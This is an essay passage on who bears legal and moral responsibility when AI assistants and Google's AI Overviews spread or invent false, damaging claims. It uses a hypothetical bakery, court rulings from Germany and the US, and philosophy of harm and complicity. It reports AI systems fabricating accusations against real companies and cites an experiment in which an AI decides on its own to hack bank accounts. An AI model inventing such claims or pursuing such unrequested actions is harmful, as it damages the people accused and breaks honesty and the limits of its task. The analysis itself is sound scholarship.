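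Even where Section 230 applies, it now protects companies less from the cost of a lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, so a company that loses a Section 230 argument early on usually has to wait until the case ends to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this will mean long, expensive lawsuits for large and small services. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the ruling because companies will find it harder to withhold internal documents. Members of Congress have talked about reforming or repealing the statute, but Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the courts have already made it much less useful.

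### Notice in Europe

European law is closer to the rule for bookshops. Articles 4 to 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, protect three kinds of service. A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A caching service, which keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, has similar protection. A host, such as a social network, is not liable for what its users store if it does not know the material is illegal, or if it removes the material quickly after finding out.

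A host does not lose this protection merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith, so the regulation avoids the *Prodigy* problem while keeping the notice requirement. The regulation also leaves national courts free to order a service to stop an infringement. A European bakery might therefore get a court order against a host that owed it no damages.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same thinking to search engines in 2018. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, summarises the reasoning. People need search engines to make sensible use of the internet, and a general duty to check results would threaten the engines' existence. A search company also usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it cannot easily investigate a complaint. It therefore has to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.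 This protects search companies more than a simple notice rule would, because a complaint about the bakery would require action only if the company could readily see that the inspectors had never closed it.

The court's 2013 ruling on autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms as a person types, is more useful for AI companies. A businessman found that Google's suggestions paired his name with the German words for "fraud" and "Scientology". The judges held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions as its own content, because its software had processed users' searches and formed the combinations rather than passively passing on what people had typed. Even so, Google normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

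A company can be the source of the words and still be liable only after notice, because nobody can expect it to foresee every harmful combination its software will produce. An AI company could make the same argument without comparing itself to a bookshop. However, the Munich court rejected the comparison between suggested search terms and Google's AI Overviews, because a suggested term only helps to frame a question, while an overview answers it.

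### A bookshop that rewrites its books

An assistant that only lists links to pages about the bakery is carrying others' words. The customer can open the blog and see who wrote the post, how it reads and whether anyone has corrected it. Quoting the blogger's sentence word for word beside a link is nearly the same, though the assistant has chosen which sentence to show. Many legal scholars doubt that Section 230 protects AI-written text, but a company could ask a court to apply the bookshop rule even without the statute's protection.

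A summary with a link is harder to classify. If it faithfully states the blogger's accusation, it adds no new one, so under the reasoning in *Roommates.com* a company could argue that the unlawful part came entirely from the blogger. That is probably the best argument for treating an assistant as a carrier.

The argument works only if the assistant's summary is faithful to its source. If the blogger wrote that a neighbour had heard rumours of rats and the assistant states that inspectors found them, the assistant has made the claim worse, and suing the blogger would not fully repair the damage. A link to the source does not guarantee faithfulness. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that assistants may cite a page that merely cites the original, attribute made-up claims to a real source, or invent the source. A book's cover, by contrast,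 almost always names the author correctly. Nobody else wrote the claim about the kitchen fire, so the assistant is not repeating anyone's words and the argument gives the provider no protection.

The reason for excusing carriers from checking is also weaker here. A bookseller cannot read every book in the shop, but the provider's software processes every page it uses in an answer. The software could compare its summary with the page, or look up the inspectors' register, before the customer sees the answer. Such checks would take time and money and would miss some errors. But they are possible, so a provider that claims it cannot check is really objecting to the expense, and a court could reasonably ask how large that expense is.

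Society also needs some carriers more than others. Search engines made the web usable, and a rule that closed them down would do great damage. If the assistant offered no summaries, the customer could still find the blog through links. Sadeddine and colleagues also worry that if people put every question to an assistant, they may stop visiting the pages it draws on, and writers may lose their reason to produce them. A bookshop, by contrast, makes its money by getting books to readers.

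Notice is harder to apply to an assistant than to a bookseller. The victim's friends may see a libellous book on a shelf, and the bookseller can remove every copy. The bakery's owner may never learn what an assistant told a customer in private. If the owner does find out and complains, blocking the sentence in the complaint would not be enough, because the assistant may word the claim differently next time. The provider would have to stop the claim about the rats in any wording, including after the assistant finds it on another page that copied the blog.

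## The view that an AI that rewrites its sources speaks for itself

The comparison with a bookshop holds only while the assistant passes on someone else's words. If an assistant reads the blog post and writes its own sentence about the bakery, the blogger did not write that sentence. Some courts and scholars treat the provider as its author when deciding who is responsible. In their view, the bakery can object to the assistant's answer as it could to a newspaper article, and the provider can't excuse itself by pointing to the blog.

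Under the republication rule, the result would be the same even for a word-for-word copy. This view needn't go that far, because it can still treat a provider that only links or quotes as a carrier. The provider becomes a speaker when its software writes its own wording. A regional court in Munich has made the fullest argument for this view so far, in a case about a company accused of a scam it had nothing to do with.

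### A publisher and somebody else's scam

In January 2026 a Google user searched for a Munich publishing house's online shop along with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview above the results opened with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to two other firms and to subscription traps, set out the typical features of the scam, and advised readers to refuse unjustified bills and get legal help. A search six days later produced another "Yes" and a claim that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

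The publisher provided a sworn statement that it had no connection with either firm, and Google offered nothing to the contrary. Both overviews cited an article that did not mention the publisher, in which a law firm warned the public about a different company. Google's software had apparently mixed up businesses with similar names, much as language models do when they combine two people with the same name in one biography.

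On 2 February the publisher's lawyers demanded that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later, Google was still showing a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges found that it had never compared the overview with its source pages. The overview later changed, and one version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

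On 28 May 2026 LG München I granted the publisher and one of its subsidiaries an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. It said this violation was not obvious because it could not know whether the publisher was connected with the other firms.

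### How a company makes content its own

German law lets a victim demand that someone stop an unlawful interference even if that person was not at fault. Courts distinguish a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to harm that somebody else causes. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that ordinary search engines are indirect interferers, so they become liable only after they are notified of an obvious violation.

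A company is directly responsible for other people's content if it makes that content its own, which German lawyers call *Zu-eigen-Machen*, or adoption. Under the Federal Court of Justice's test, a company adopts content when a sensible average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it has visibly taken responsibility for the content. The court also wants judges to be cautious before they find that a company identifies with what others wrote. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a company that adopts content is liable in principle as if it had written the content itself.

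The Munich judges distinguished the overview from a results page, which lists links with short previews. The overview summarised and evaluated the pages in new words. It affirmed the user's suspicion, then described the signs of the scam and gave advice, an arrangement that none of the linked pages had. Google had introduced this system and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the judges concluded that it had to accept the results as its own.

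They gave the most weight to what the overview had added. No linked page connected the publisher with the other firm or accused it of frequently changing its name. Only Google had made these statements.

Google replied that users can see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered with a rule from press law. Because some readers look only at the front page, a newspaper is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. An overview is just as complete, and the judges saw nothing in this one to suggest that it might be unreliable. They also doubted that Google could expect users to check every link, since the overview would then save them very little work.

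The older rulings that spared search engines did not help Google either. People can navigate the web with links alone, so society does not need overviews the way it needs search. And Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

The last main argument was that requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would have left the publisher with nobody to sue over a falsehood that took some investigation to detect. The publisher could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because they had never made the claim.

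The judges clearly rejected limiting a provider's liability to obvious violations. They left open whether a provider needs to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained twice. A later court could therefore agree that an overview is Google's own statement and still excuse Google until someone complains.

The judges also gave Google less protection as a speaker than they would have given a newspaper. They treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. Holding Google liable as a speaker while giving it only part of a speaker's freedom is awkward but not contradictory, because companies are often responsible for products that don't express their views.

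### How much depends on invention

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reduces the judgment to three arguments: overviews use their own words, they contain claims that no source made, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. The last two would fail if Google had faithfully summarised a false page.

Suppose an assistant reads the blogger's post and accurately repeats its false claim that inspectors closed the bakery because of rats. The assistant has added no claim of its own, and the bakery can sue the blogger, if it can find them. The point about checking is also much weaker here, because the answer matches the blog post. To catch the error, the provider would have to consult the inspectors' register, which is a heavier duty than the one the Munich judges described.

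That leaves the new wording and the control of the system, and one passage in the judgment suggests that these are enough. Google had submitted customer reviews with complaints about the publisher and argued that parts of the overview came from them. The disputed claims were that the publisher demanded money from people who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content they had bought, often changed its name, and ignored calls and letters. The judges barred all of them. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users did not show this. Google also could not present the claims as other people's statements, because it had written sentences that did not appear word for word in the reviews.

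Read literally, this passage covers almost everything an assistant writes, including a faithful sentence about the rats. But it is short, and the case was mainly about invented claims. The judges had already found that no linked page contained the claim about changing names, and they did not establish how closely the overview followed the reviews. The passage is therefore weak support for the view that a faithful summary of a false page is always the provider's own statement.

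The court rejected two of the publisher's requests, and both rejections are relevant to other answers about the bakery. One request concerned a statement that the publisher worked with a certain debt-collection agency. The statement would not damage a company's reputation enough for Google to have to prove it true, so the publisher had to prove it false and had not. The bakery could perhaps use the same reasoning against the invented kitchen fire. It would have to show that there was no fire, which should be easy, whereas an American libel claim might fail because having a fire does not disgrace a business.

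The other request concerned an accusation that readers might have inferred from the overviews, though neither stated it. German courts forbid an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. An assistant that only recommends other bread shops would almost certainly be safe under this rule.

### The perfume case in Berlin

Four days later, another German court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company from a perfume group wanted to stop Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, a search tool that works like a chatbot, from mentioning its brands in lists of "fragrance twins". These are cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. Google's software had compiled the lists at users' request, with links to the sellers.

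The company relied mainly on EU trade mark law, which forbids others to use a protected mark in trade without permission. The court had to decide whether Google itself had used the brand names. This required Google to control the use and to make the names part of its own commercial communication, and the judges found that it did neither. In their view, a reasonably attentive user recognises the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content. They thought this would be so even if the text didn't expressly refer to its sources. They also held that Google does not steer the content of an answer, which depends on what third parties have published and how well it fits the question.

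The Munich judges had stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms. Google does design the system, but nobody there decides what it will write about a given perfume or publisher. Control over the design seems more relevant to falsehoods than control over individual answers, because a company can make its software check an answer against its sources without knowing in advance what the answer will be.

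The Berlin ruling is not a direct contradiction. Using a trade mark is a technical concept, and a company can publish a sentence about a perfume without using the brand in that sense. Nobody complained that the lists were false. The perfume company also said it was not accusing Google of failing to act after notice, so the court did not consider that question. But the judges explicitly stated that Google had not made the content its own or visibly taken responsibility for it. This is the language of the adoption doctrine, so Google's lawyers will probably cite the ruling in defamation cases. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the German law firm Grünecker, presents the two rulings as parts of an emerging debate.

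Neither court held that a provider speaks for itself when its AI invents a claim but carries others' words when its AI repeats one. That rule would reconcile the two decisions, since the Berlin lists apparently followed the linked pages and the Munich overviews did not. Both courts instead asked how an overview appears to an average user, and an accurate summary looks the same as an invented one. A customer who reads that the bakery had rats, or that it had a fire, sees a confidently worded sentence either way, perhaps with a link beside it. If appearance decides who is speaking, the answer has to be the same for both sentences. The judges also relied on their own idea of the average user and cited no evidence about how people read overviews.

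A higher court may settle some of this. Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reported that the Munich ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google told a technology news site that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews work, but did not explain where the errors end and normal operation begins. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and no further, because German law does not let interim injunction cases reach the Federal Court of Justice.

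Vetrugno lists three other German rulings in line with Munich's. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for such overviews under competition law, and later that month a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal, so the Federal Court may take up the subject in that case. Vetrugno sees the courts converging but does not discuss the Berlin ruling, which suggests that the courts agree less when the AI has invented nothing.

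### The American version of the argument

In the United States, the question of who is speaking arises mostly under Section 230, which covers only other people's information. Volokh has argued since 2023 that the statute does not cover text composed by an AI company's own program, because the company is then the provider of the information. This argument is strongest for invented falsehoods, where the company has plainly contributed to what makes the text unlawful. A company sued over an accurate paraphrase can still argue from the Roommates.com case that the unlawful part came from the source.

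*Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about fraudulent share advertisements, is the closest an American court has come to treating rewording as authorship. According to the complaint, Meta's software produced variations on an advertiser's message, with new text and images, so a scammer who asked for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns would get a whole set. Meta pointed out that the idea came from the scammers. Judge Richard Seeborg agreed that the tool would not have produced the language without them, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

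Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that one could read the decision as meaning that Section 230 protects very little generative AI output. On that reading, it would protect a model that reproduced a page or a user's words verbatim, but not anything newly written, so the bakery's claim over a paraphrase of the blog could go ahead. But the case involved more than a change of wording, because the judge was considering allegations that the tool had generated some of the false statements itself.

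On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*. Those claimants complained that Meta's algorithms spread the fraudulent advertisements, not that its software helped write them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen to lie, and that Section 230 protected Meta's neutral distribution tools. Under the two rulings, Meta could be liable for a sentence its software wrote for a scammer but not for showing a scammer's own sentence to many people, although the second may do far more damage.

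Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because a 1998 federal statute bars this type of state-law suit over false statements in connection with buying securities. The claimants had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the statements, but that argument brought them under the securities statute. Another federal judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The statute would not bar a libel suit by a bakery, but the earlier ruling in *Bouck* would not be binding there, because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge.

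Some lawyers think Seeborg was wrong about Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool depends on what its user types and works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. They compare it to older advertising tools that courts have treated as neutral. The argument applies well to an advertiser who enters a fraudulent promise into the software. It applies much less well to the bakery's customer, who only asked whether the shop was open and gave the tool no accusation to process. It applies better to the customer who demanded a letter to the council about rats.

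*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is the American case that most resembles Munich. In 2024, managers at Wolf River, a Minnesota solar installer, found that Google's AI Overviews said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the overview cited newspaper and radio articles, consumer reviews and a press release from the attorney general, and that according to the complaint none of them mentioned Wolf River. The press release was about cases against other solar companies and lenders.

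The company has unusually good evidence of harm. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, and a non-profit organisation withdrew from projects worth about $174,000, both citing the supposed legal trouble. Wolf River estimates that it lost about $25 million in sales in 2024 and that its total damages are between $110 million and $210 million, but it will have to show how much of the loss came from the overviews. Volokh still considers the case much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River has specific losses and, unlike the activist Robby Starbuck, who is also suing Google, does not appear to be a public figure.

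So far the courts have decided only where to hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a January ruling by a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, who sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Google had 30 days to move it to federal court after receiving a March 2025 letter that put the losses at $24.7 million, but waited until June. The ruling left open whether Section 230 applies and whether Google is the speaker, and no state court decision on either question has become public. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a similar suit against Google by the author James Keene to proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

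In both the Wolf River and Munich cases, software attached real accusations to the wrong company. A ruling for Wolf River would do little to settle who is responsible when the source page itself was false.

### If every rewording is authorship

Language models reword nearly everything they take from a source. If new wording is enough to make the provider an author, its assistant originates nearly every claim it repeats, and the repeated claim about the rats is no different from the invented one about the kitchen fire. That is hard to accept, because the claim about the rats existed before the assistant wrote anything and will still be online if the provider switches the assistant off.

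This view would also have odd results. An assistant that copied the blogger's sentence exactly might count as a carrier, while one that softened it to "there have been reports of rats" would count as an author, even though the softer answer does the bakery less harm. A provider could protect itself by making its assistant copy its sources more closely, including their most harmful claims.

Supporters of the view can reply that being a speaker settles only whether the provider can be held liable at all. A newspaper that prints a rumour and one that makes up a story are both publishers, but a court can treat the second more harshly when it considers fault and damages. This reply works for claims for money but helps less in a case like the Munich one, where the claimants wanted an order to stop and fault was irrelevant. Still, an order to stop repeating a falsehood is a fairly light burden,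 and it is not obvious that a company should be spared it because someone else made the false claim first.

A different answer distinguishes writing a sentence from originating the accusation in it. A translator who puts a libellous German article into English chooses every English word, but nobody would call the translator the source of the libel. An assistant that summarises the blog faithfully is in a similar position. It becomes the author of an accusation when it changes the content, for example by turning a neighbour's rumour into an inspectors' finding or by attaching another town's rats to the local bakery. This answer preserves the distinction between inventing and repeating, and it fits the weight that the Munich judges gave to statements that appeared in no linked page. But the view then adds nothing on faithful repetition, and the bakery would again have to argue about whether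 the provider is a republisher or a bookshop.

The doctrine of adoption suggests a better line, under which the provider speaks for itself when its assistant asserts a claim, whoever made it first, but not necessarily when the assistant reports one. An assistant can reword a claim without vouching for it, as when it writes that a local blogger has accused the bakery of having rats. Vouching was part of the Munich court's reasoning, since the judges pointed out that the overviews answered "Yes" to the user's question and went on to give advice. Flat statements about the rats and the fire would then be treated alike, which seems right because the customer receives the same unqualified assurance. Responsibility would still be shared differently, since the bakery can also pursue the blogger over the rats but can pursue only the provider over the fire.

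Providers can also act on this distinction. A company cannot foresee every false page its assistant will read, but it can decide how the assistant writes about claims that rest on a single weak source. A phrase like "according to a local blog" is easy to add, but it may change very little for the reader. If naming a source were always enough, a provider could attach one to every sentence and again be no more responsible than a bookshop is for the books it sells.

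## The view that responsibility follows the harm added

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would ask how many people believe a falsehood because of the assistant's answer and what those people then do, not who wrote the sentence or who made the claim first. On this view, a blogger who starts a rumor among 200 readers may do less damage than an assistant that repeats it to a whole town. Adding "according to a local blog" to the answer helps only if it leaves fewer customers believing the claim about the rats.

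### Counting believers

Suppose 10,000 people ask the assistant about the bakery. If it states flatly that inspectors found rats, 40% believe it. If it names the blog, 20% do. Without any answer, 5% would have believed the claim anyway, because a neighbour had told them or a search had led them to the post. These numbers are invented, but the same sum works with any others:

believers added = people who ask × (share who believe after the answer − share who would have believed anyway)

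For the flat sentence about rats, this gives 10,000 × (0.40 − 0.05), or 3,500. The baseline for the kitchen fire is zero, because nobody would believe in it if the assistant hadn't made it up. An answer that cites the inspectors' register can make the result negative. The last row of the table assumes that only 1% of customers still believe in the rats after reading such an answer.

| Answer | Believers afterwards | Would have believed anyway | Believers the assistant adds |
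|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fire | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Rats, stated flatly | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Rats, "according to a local blog" | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Rats, with a rebuttal | 100 | 500 | −400 |

The invented fire adds 500 more believers than the flat claim about rats, because 500 people would have believed the blogger's claim anyway. On this view, that is the only difference between inventing and repeating in this case. If a national newspaper had carried the rat story and already convinced 30% of the customers, the flat repetition would have added only 1,000 believers. If nobody had read the blogger's post, repeating it would have been as bad as making it up.

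The number of believers is also only a rough measure of harm. Someone who believes the bakery had a fire will probably return when it reopens, while someone who believes it has rats may never go back. If the bakery permanently loses a tenth of those who believe the fire claim and half of those who believe the rat claim, it loses 400 customers to the invention and 1,750 to the repetition. A repeater can therefore do far more harm than an inventor.

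Naming the blog reduces the number of added believers from 3,500 to 1,500, but the provider is still responsible for those 1,500. This view falls between the republication rule, under which attribution is no defence, and the idea that a company speaks for itself only when its assistant vouches for a claim.

On this view, the blogger is responsible too. Without the post, none of the 4,000 would believe in the rats, so the post made a difference of 4,000 and the assistant's answers a difference of 3,500. The differences can add up to 7,500, more than the number of believers, because 3,500 people would not have believed the claim if either party had kept quiet. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which gives each contributor a fixed fraction of the result, and compared each act with what the person could have done instead. Splitting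 the 4,000 believers equally would hide the fact that the provider could have prevented 3,500 of the false beliefs by itself.

American juries often have to split fault into percentages anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a study of mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain two rules for who then pays. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault. Suppose the bakery lost $100,000 and a jury put 90% of the fault on the blogger and 10% on the provider. The provider would owe $10,000 under the first rule and could have to pay $100,000 under the second. Joint and several liability fits the harm-added view better, because the provider could have prevented most of the loss and the blogger may have no money.

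### Compared with what?

The harm added depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Compared with silence, the flat answer added 3,500 believers. If the assistant had listed links instead, some customers would have opened the blog and believed it. If 15% had done so, the flat answer would have added 2,500 believers by comparison. Compared with the rebuttal, it added 3,900.

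The choice of comparison matters most for the answer that recommends other bread shops. The customers who get it already believe in the rats, so it adds no believers compared with silence, but it leaves nearly all of them in error compared with the rebuttal. Most people would probably find it less serious than the flat claim. The traditional reason is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, as pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. Consequentialists tend to reject that distinction. Those who do must either blame the provider for every false belief that its assistant could have corrected, or find another reason to compare the answer with silence.

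The distinction doesn't clearly favour the provider. People expect more of a lifeguard than of a passer-by, and a company that invites the public to ask it questions is at least somewhat like a lifeguard.

A consequentialist can judge either a single answer or the practice behind it. An assistant that repeats what it finds on the web will often repeat something true. If nine out of ten of the hygiene warnings it passes on are accurate, the practice protects many customers for each bakery it wrongs. Invented closures protect almost nobody, because they are true only by luck. A consequentialist who judges practices therefore has a reason to treat inventing as worse than repeating, even when one invention and one repetition mislead the same number of people. The benefit to customers is also a reason to want assistants to repeat warnings with care instead of withholding them, though the wronged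 bakery is still harmed.

### When each repeater adds almost nothing

Repeating a falsehood that has already spread widely adds few new believers. If 38% of the customers had already believed in the rats, the assistant's flat statement would have added only 200 believers, and on this view its provider would bear almost no responsibility. Those who spread a famous lie would be less responsible than those who spread an obscure one, which seems backwards.

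In the extreme case, this view assigns the loss to no one. Suppose two rival assistants both retrieve the blog and state flatly that the bakery had rats. Every customer asks both, and either answer alone would have convinced the same 40%. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there are more causes than the result needed. Each company can truthfully say that customers would have believed the claim without its help, so on this view neither added any harm, although 3,500 people were misled.

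Parfit's best-known example of this kind concerns a thousand torturers. In one version, each has a single victim and turns a switch a thousand times. Nobody could feel the difference that one turn makes, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In another version, the Harmless Torturers each press a button that turns the switch once on every victim's instrument. The victims suffer as much as before, but, in the passage that the New Statesman quotes, "none of the torturers makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse".

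Few people would acquit the Harmless Torturers. Parfit's (1984) explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The same reasoning applies to good deeds. Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses Parfit's example of a thousand wounded men in the desert, in which each of a thousand other people can add a little water to a common supply. No wounded man will notice any one contribution, but together the contributions relieve a terrible thirst.

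On that account, if a thousand customers each post one line about the rats, every one of them acts wrongly, even if no reader would have thought differently with one line fewer. But Parfit had also told people to consider the difference their own act makes. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter*, argues that the two ideas are inconsistent because one of them lets mere participation count. Parfit also came to reject the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote "the mistake was mine" and defended judging each act by itself.

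A consequentialist can still appeal to probability. Kagan (2011) describes the difficult cases as those where the result is bad if enough people do something, yet no single person seems to make any difference. Often, however, one person will make a large difference and nobody knows who. Suppose the local newspaper will print the story about the rats once a hundred people have posted it, and the bakery will lose 1,000 customers as a result. Someone who posts the story with a one in a hundred chance of being the hundredth poster causes an expected loss of 10 customers, which is a serious harm to a small shop. In a related proposal, Shrader-Frechette argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the chance and the size of a harm, handles supposedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's framework does.

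This works for most crowds, where people don't know how many others have joined in, but it fails for the poster who arrives long after the newspaper has printed the story, and for the two assistants that are certain to give the same answer. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues, against Parfit, that the intention of the person acting separates wrong from permissible acts in such cases, and that intentions also affect how much compensation someone can owe. A rival baker who spitefully joins in would be in the wrong even if the rumour had already done all the harm. But neither AI company intended anything towards the bakery, so this account would seem to clear both of them.

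A provider is also closer to the torturer who turns the switch a thousand times on a single victim than to a Harmless Torturer. Each flat answer about the rats looks trivial because it adds only about a third of a believer on average, but one company gives all 10,000 answers, and all of them harm the same bakery. It makes more sense to judge the company's decision about how its assistant handles a claim that rests on one blog than to judge each answer separately, because that decision has a large effect. The problem of tiny contributions remains for the individual customers who pass the story on, and for an industry in which several assistants draw on the same page.

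### Principals and accomplices

Many philosophers think responsibility depends on more than the difference a person makes, because people can share in a wrong without changing its outcome. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000). Under his Complicity Principle, people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, regardless of how much difference they make.

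Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that Kutz contrasts this principle with two more familiar ones. One holds people accountable only for harms that their own acts made a difference to, and the other only for events they controlled. The harm-added view is a quantitative version of the first. Kutz's principle would cover the thousand customers if they were campaigning against the bakery together, but not if each merely happened to mention the rats.

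It is also hard to see how the provider takes part in anything with the blogger. They have no common project, and the blogger may not know that the assistant exists. Kutz's example of an engineer suggests when that would change. The engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company also puts them into land mines for export. Kutz considers the engineer complicit, whatever the engineer's doubts, for continuing to work with the company. A provider would be in a somewhat similar position if it had reason to believe that a propaganda outfit was writing pages for assistants to repeat, and kept retrieving those pages.

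The principle is more useful inside the AI company. One team may have tuned the assistant to sound confident, another may have chosen which sites it reads, and a manager may have decided against checking official registers. Each can blame the others for the flat claim about the rats. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist researcher in a university laboratory whose military funders will probably use its work for weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that this is no excuse because her work makes no sense without the larger project.

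Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves well enough to believe their excuses. Pauer-Studer thinks it is better to test whether the person's description of the job is coherent given the institution's rules and aims. That test seems well suited to companies, because a firm that markets an assistant as a way to get answers can't coherently add that it never meant anyone to take the answers as true.

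Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, ask for less than Kutz. They don't require an accomplice to share the wrongdoer's purpose, or to join in any common action. Knowingly contributing is enough. How much blame the accomplice deserves then depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how far the accomplice is responsible for the act that contributed to it;
- how much that act contributed, or might have contributed;
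- how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

The harm-added view keeps only the third factor, contribution. In the case of the flat answer about the rats, the provider's contribution is large, but there is no shared purpose. Its responsibility is slight while nobody at the company has heard of the bakery, and greater once the baker has complained. The spiteful rival who forwards the post to three friends contributes very little but fully shares the blogger's purpose, if the blogger was lying. Lepora and Goodin don't give weights that would settle which is worse, and probably no one could. But their list explains why people can reasonably feel angrier at the rival while wanting the company to pay.

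Their scheme also separates people who look guilty but contributed nothing from people who did contribute. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, it divides contributors into accomplices who deserve no blame, accomplices who deserve some, and co-principals, who are wrongdoers in their own right. In the case of the invented fire, the provider has nobody to be an accomplice to, so it is the only candidate for principal. In the case of the rats, it would be at most an accomplice, unless its assistant changed the accusation. Complicity theory therefore distinguishes inventing from repeating, which the arithmetic had treated almost alike.

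However, the line depends on somebody having done wrong in the first place. If the blogger honestly misread a notice on the wrong door, there may be no wrongdoing for the provider to be complicit in, though the bakery loses just as many customers. The same goes for the April Fool's story about bees. A theory of complicity gives little help to the victims of innocent sources, while the harm-added view covers them easily.

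Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, identify three factors that make a member of a harmful group blameworthy for more of what the others did: shared intentions, influence on one another, and common knowledge. A group chat whose members encourage each other to post about the rats may have all three. The blogger and the assistant have only influence, and only in one direction.

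### Passing on false news

Philosophers who write about ordinary people sharing false news often care more about what the sharer should have checked than about how many people the sharer misled. Ferretti (2023), in *Fake News and the Responsibilities of Citizens*, argues that citizens are responsible for the quality of the information they put on social media, whether they wrote it or are passing it on. Ferretti holds that institutions should step in only to help citizens meet their own duties.

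Under a duty like this, a customer who posts about the rats without checking has failed even if nobody believes the post. The duty also explains why the late poster and the two identical assistants are responsible, which counting the harm each one added does not. None of them can escape a duty to check by pointing out that others failed too. The duty also reflects a harm that a count of believers leaves out. Inspectors who spend a day answering calls about a shop they never closed lose that day even if no caller was convinced.

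*Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, on the ethics of gossip, defines spreading a rumour as repeating a claim from person to person with nobody taking "epistemic responsibility" for it. An assistant that writes "there have been reports of rats" does much the same thing. Flatly stating that there are rats may be worse, because it wrongly suggests that somebody has looked into the claim and is ready to defend it.

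### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame can show how far ordinary judgement agrees with either side, though not who deserves the blame. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 people on chains in which one person's action leads to another's. Participants traced the chain back and blamed whoever started it, more so when the spread led to worse consequences. This fits the harm-added view in one respect, since the blogger's post made the largest difference. However, the abstract concerns spreading behaviour in general, and people might judge the spread of false claims differently.

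Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a chain that includes an AI. About 160 British and American participants each read one of several stories in which an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each party deserved. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the AI 47 and the user 87. When the user asked only for money and the AI thought of hacking by itself, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50.

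The theft was the same, so these participants were judging by more than the harm. They blamed an AI more for coming up with the theft than for carrying out someone else's plan, which is roughly the difference between inventing and repeating. The comparison is loose because the blogger never told the assistant to do anything. It fits better when a customer demands a letter to the council about the rats. A further experiment added the AI's developer to the story, and participants judged the developer to be a strong cause of the theft. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user's part but not the AI's.

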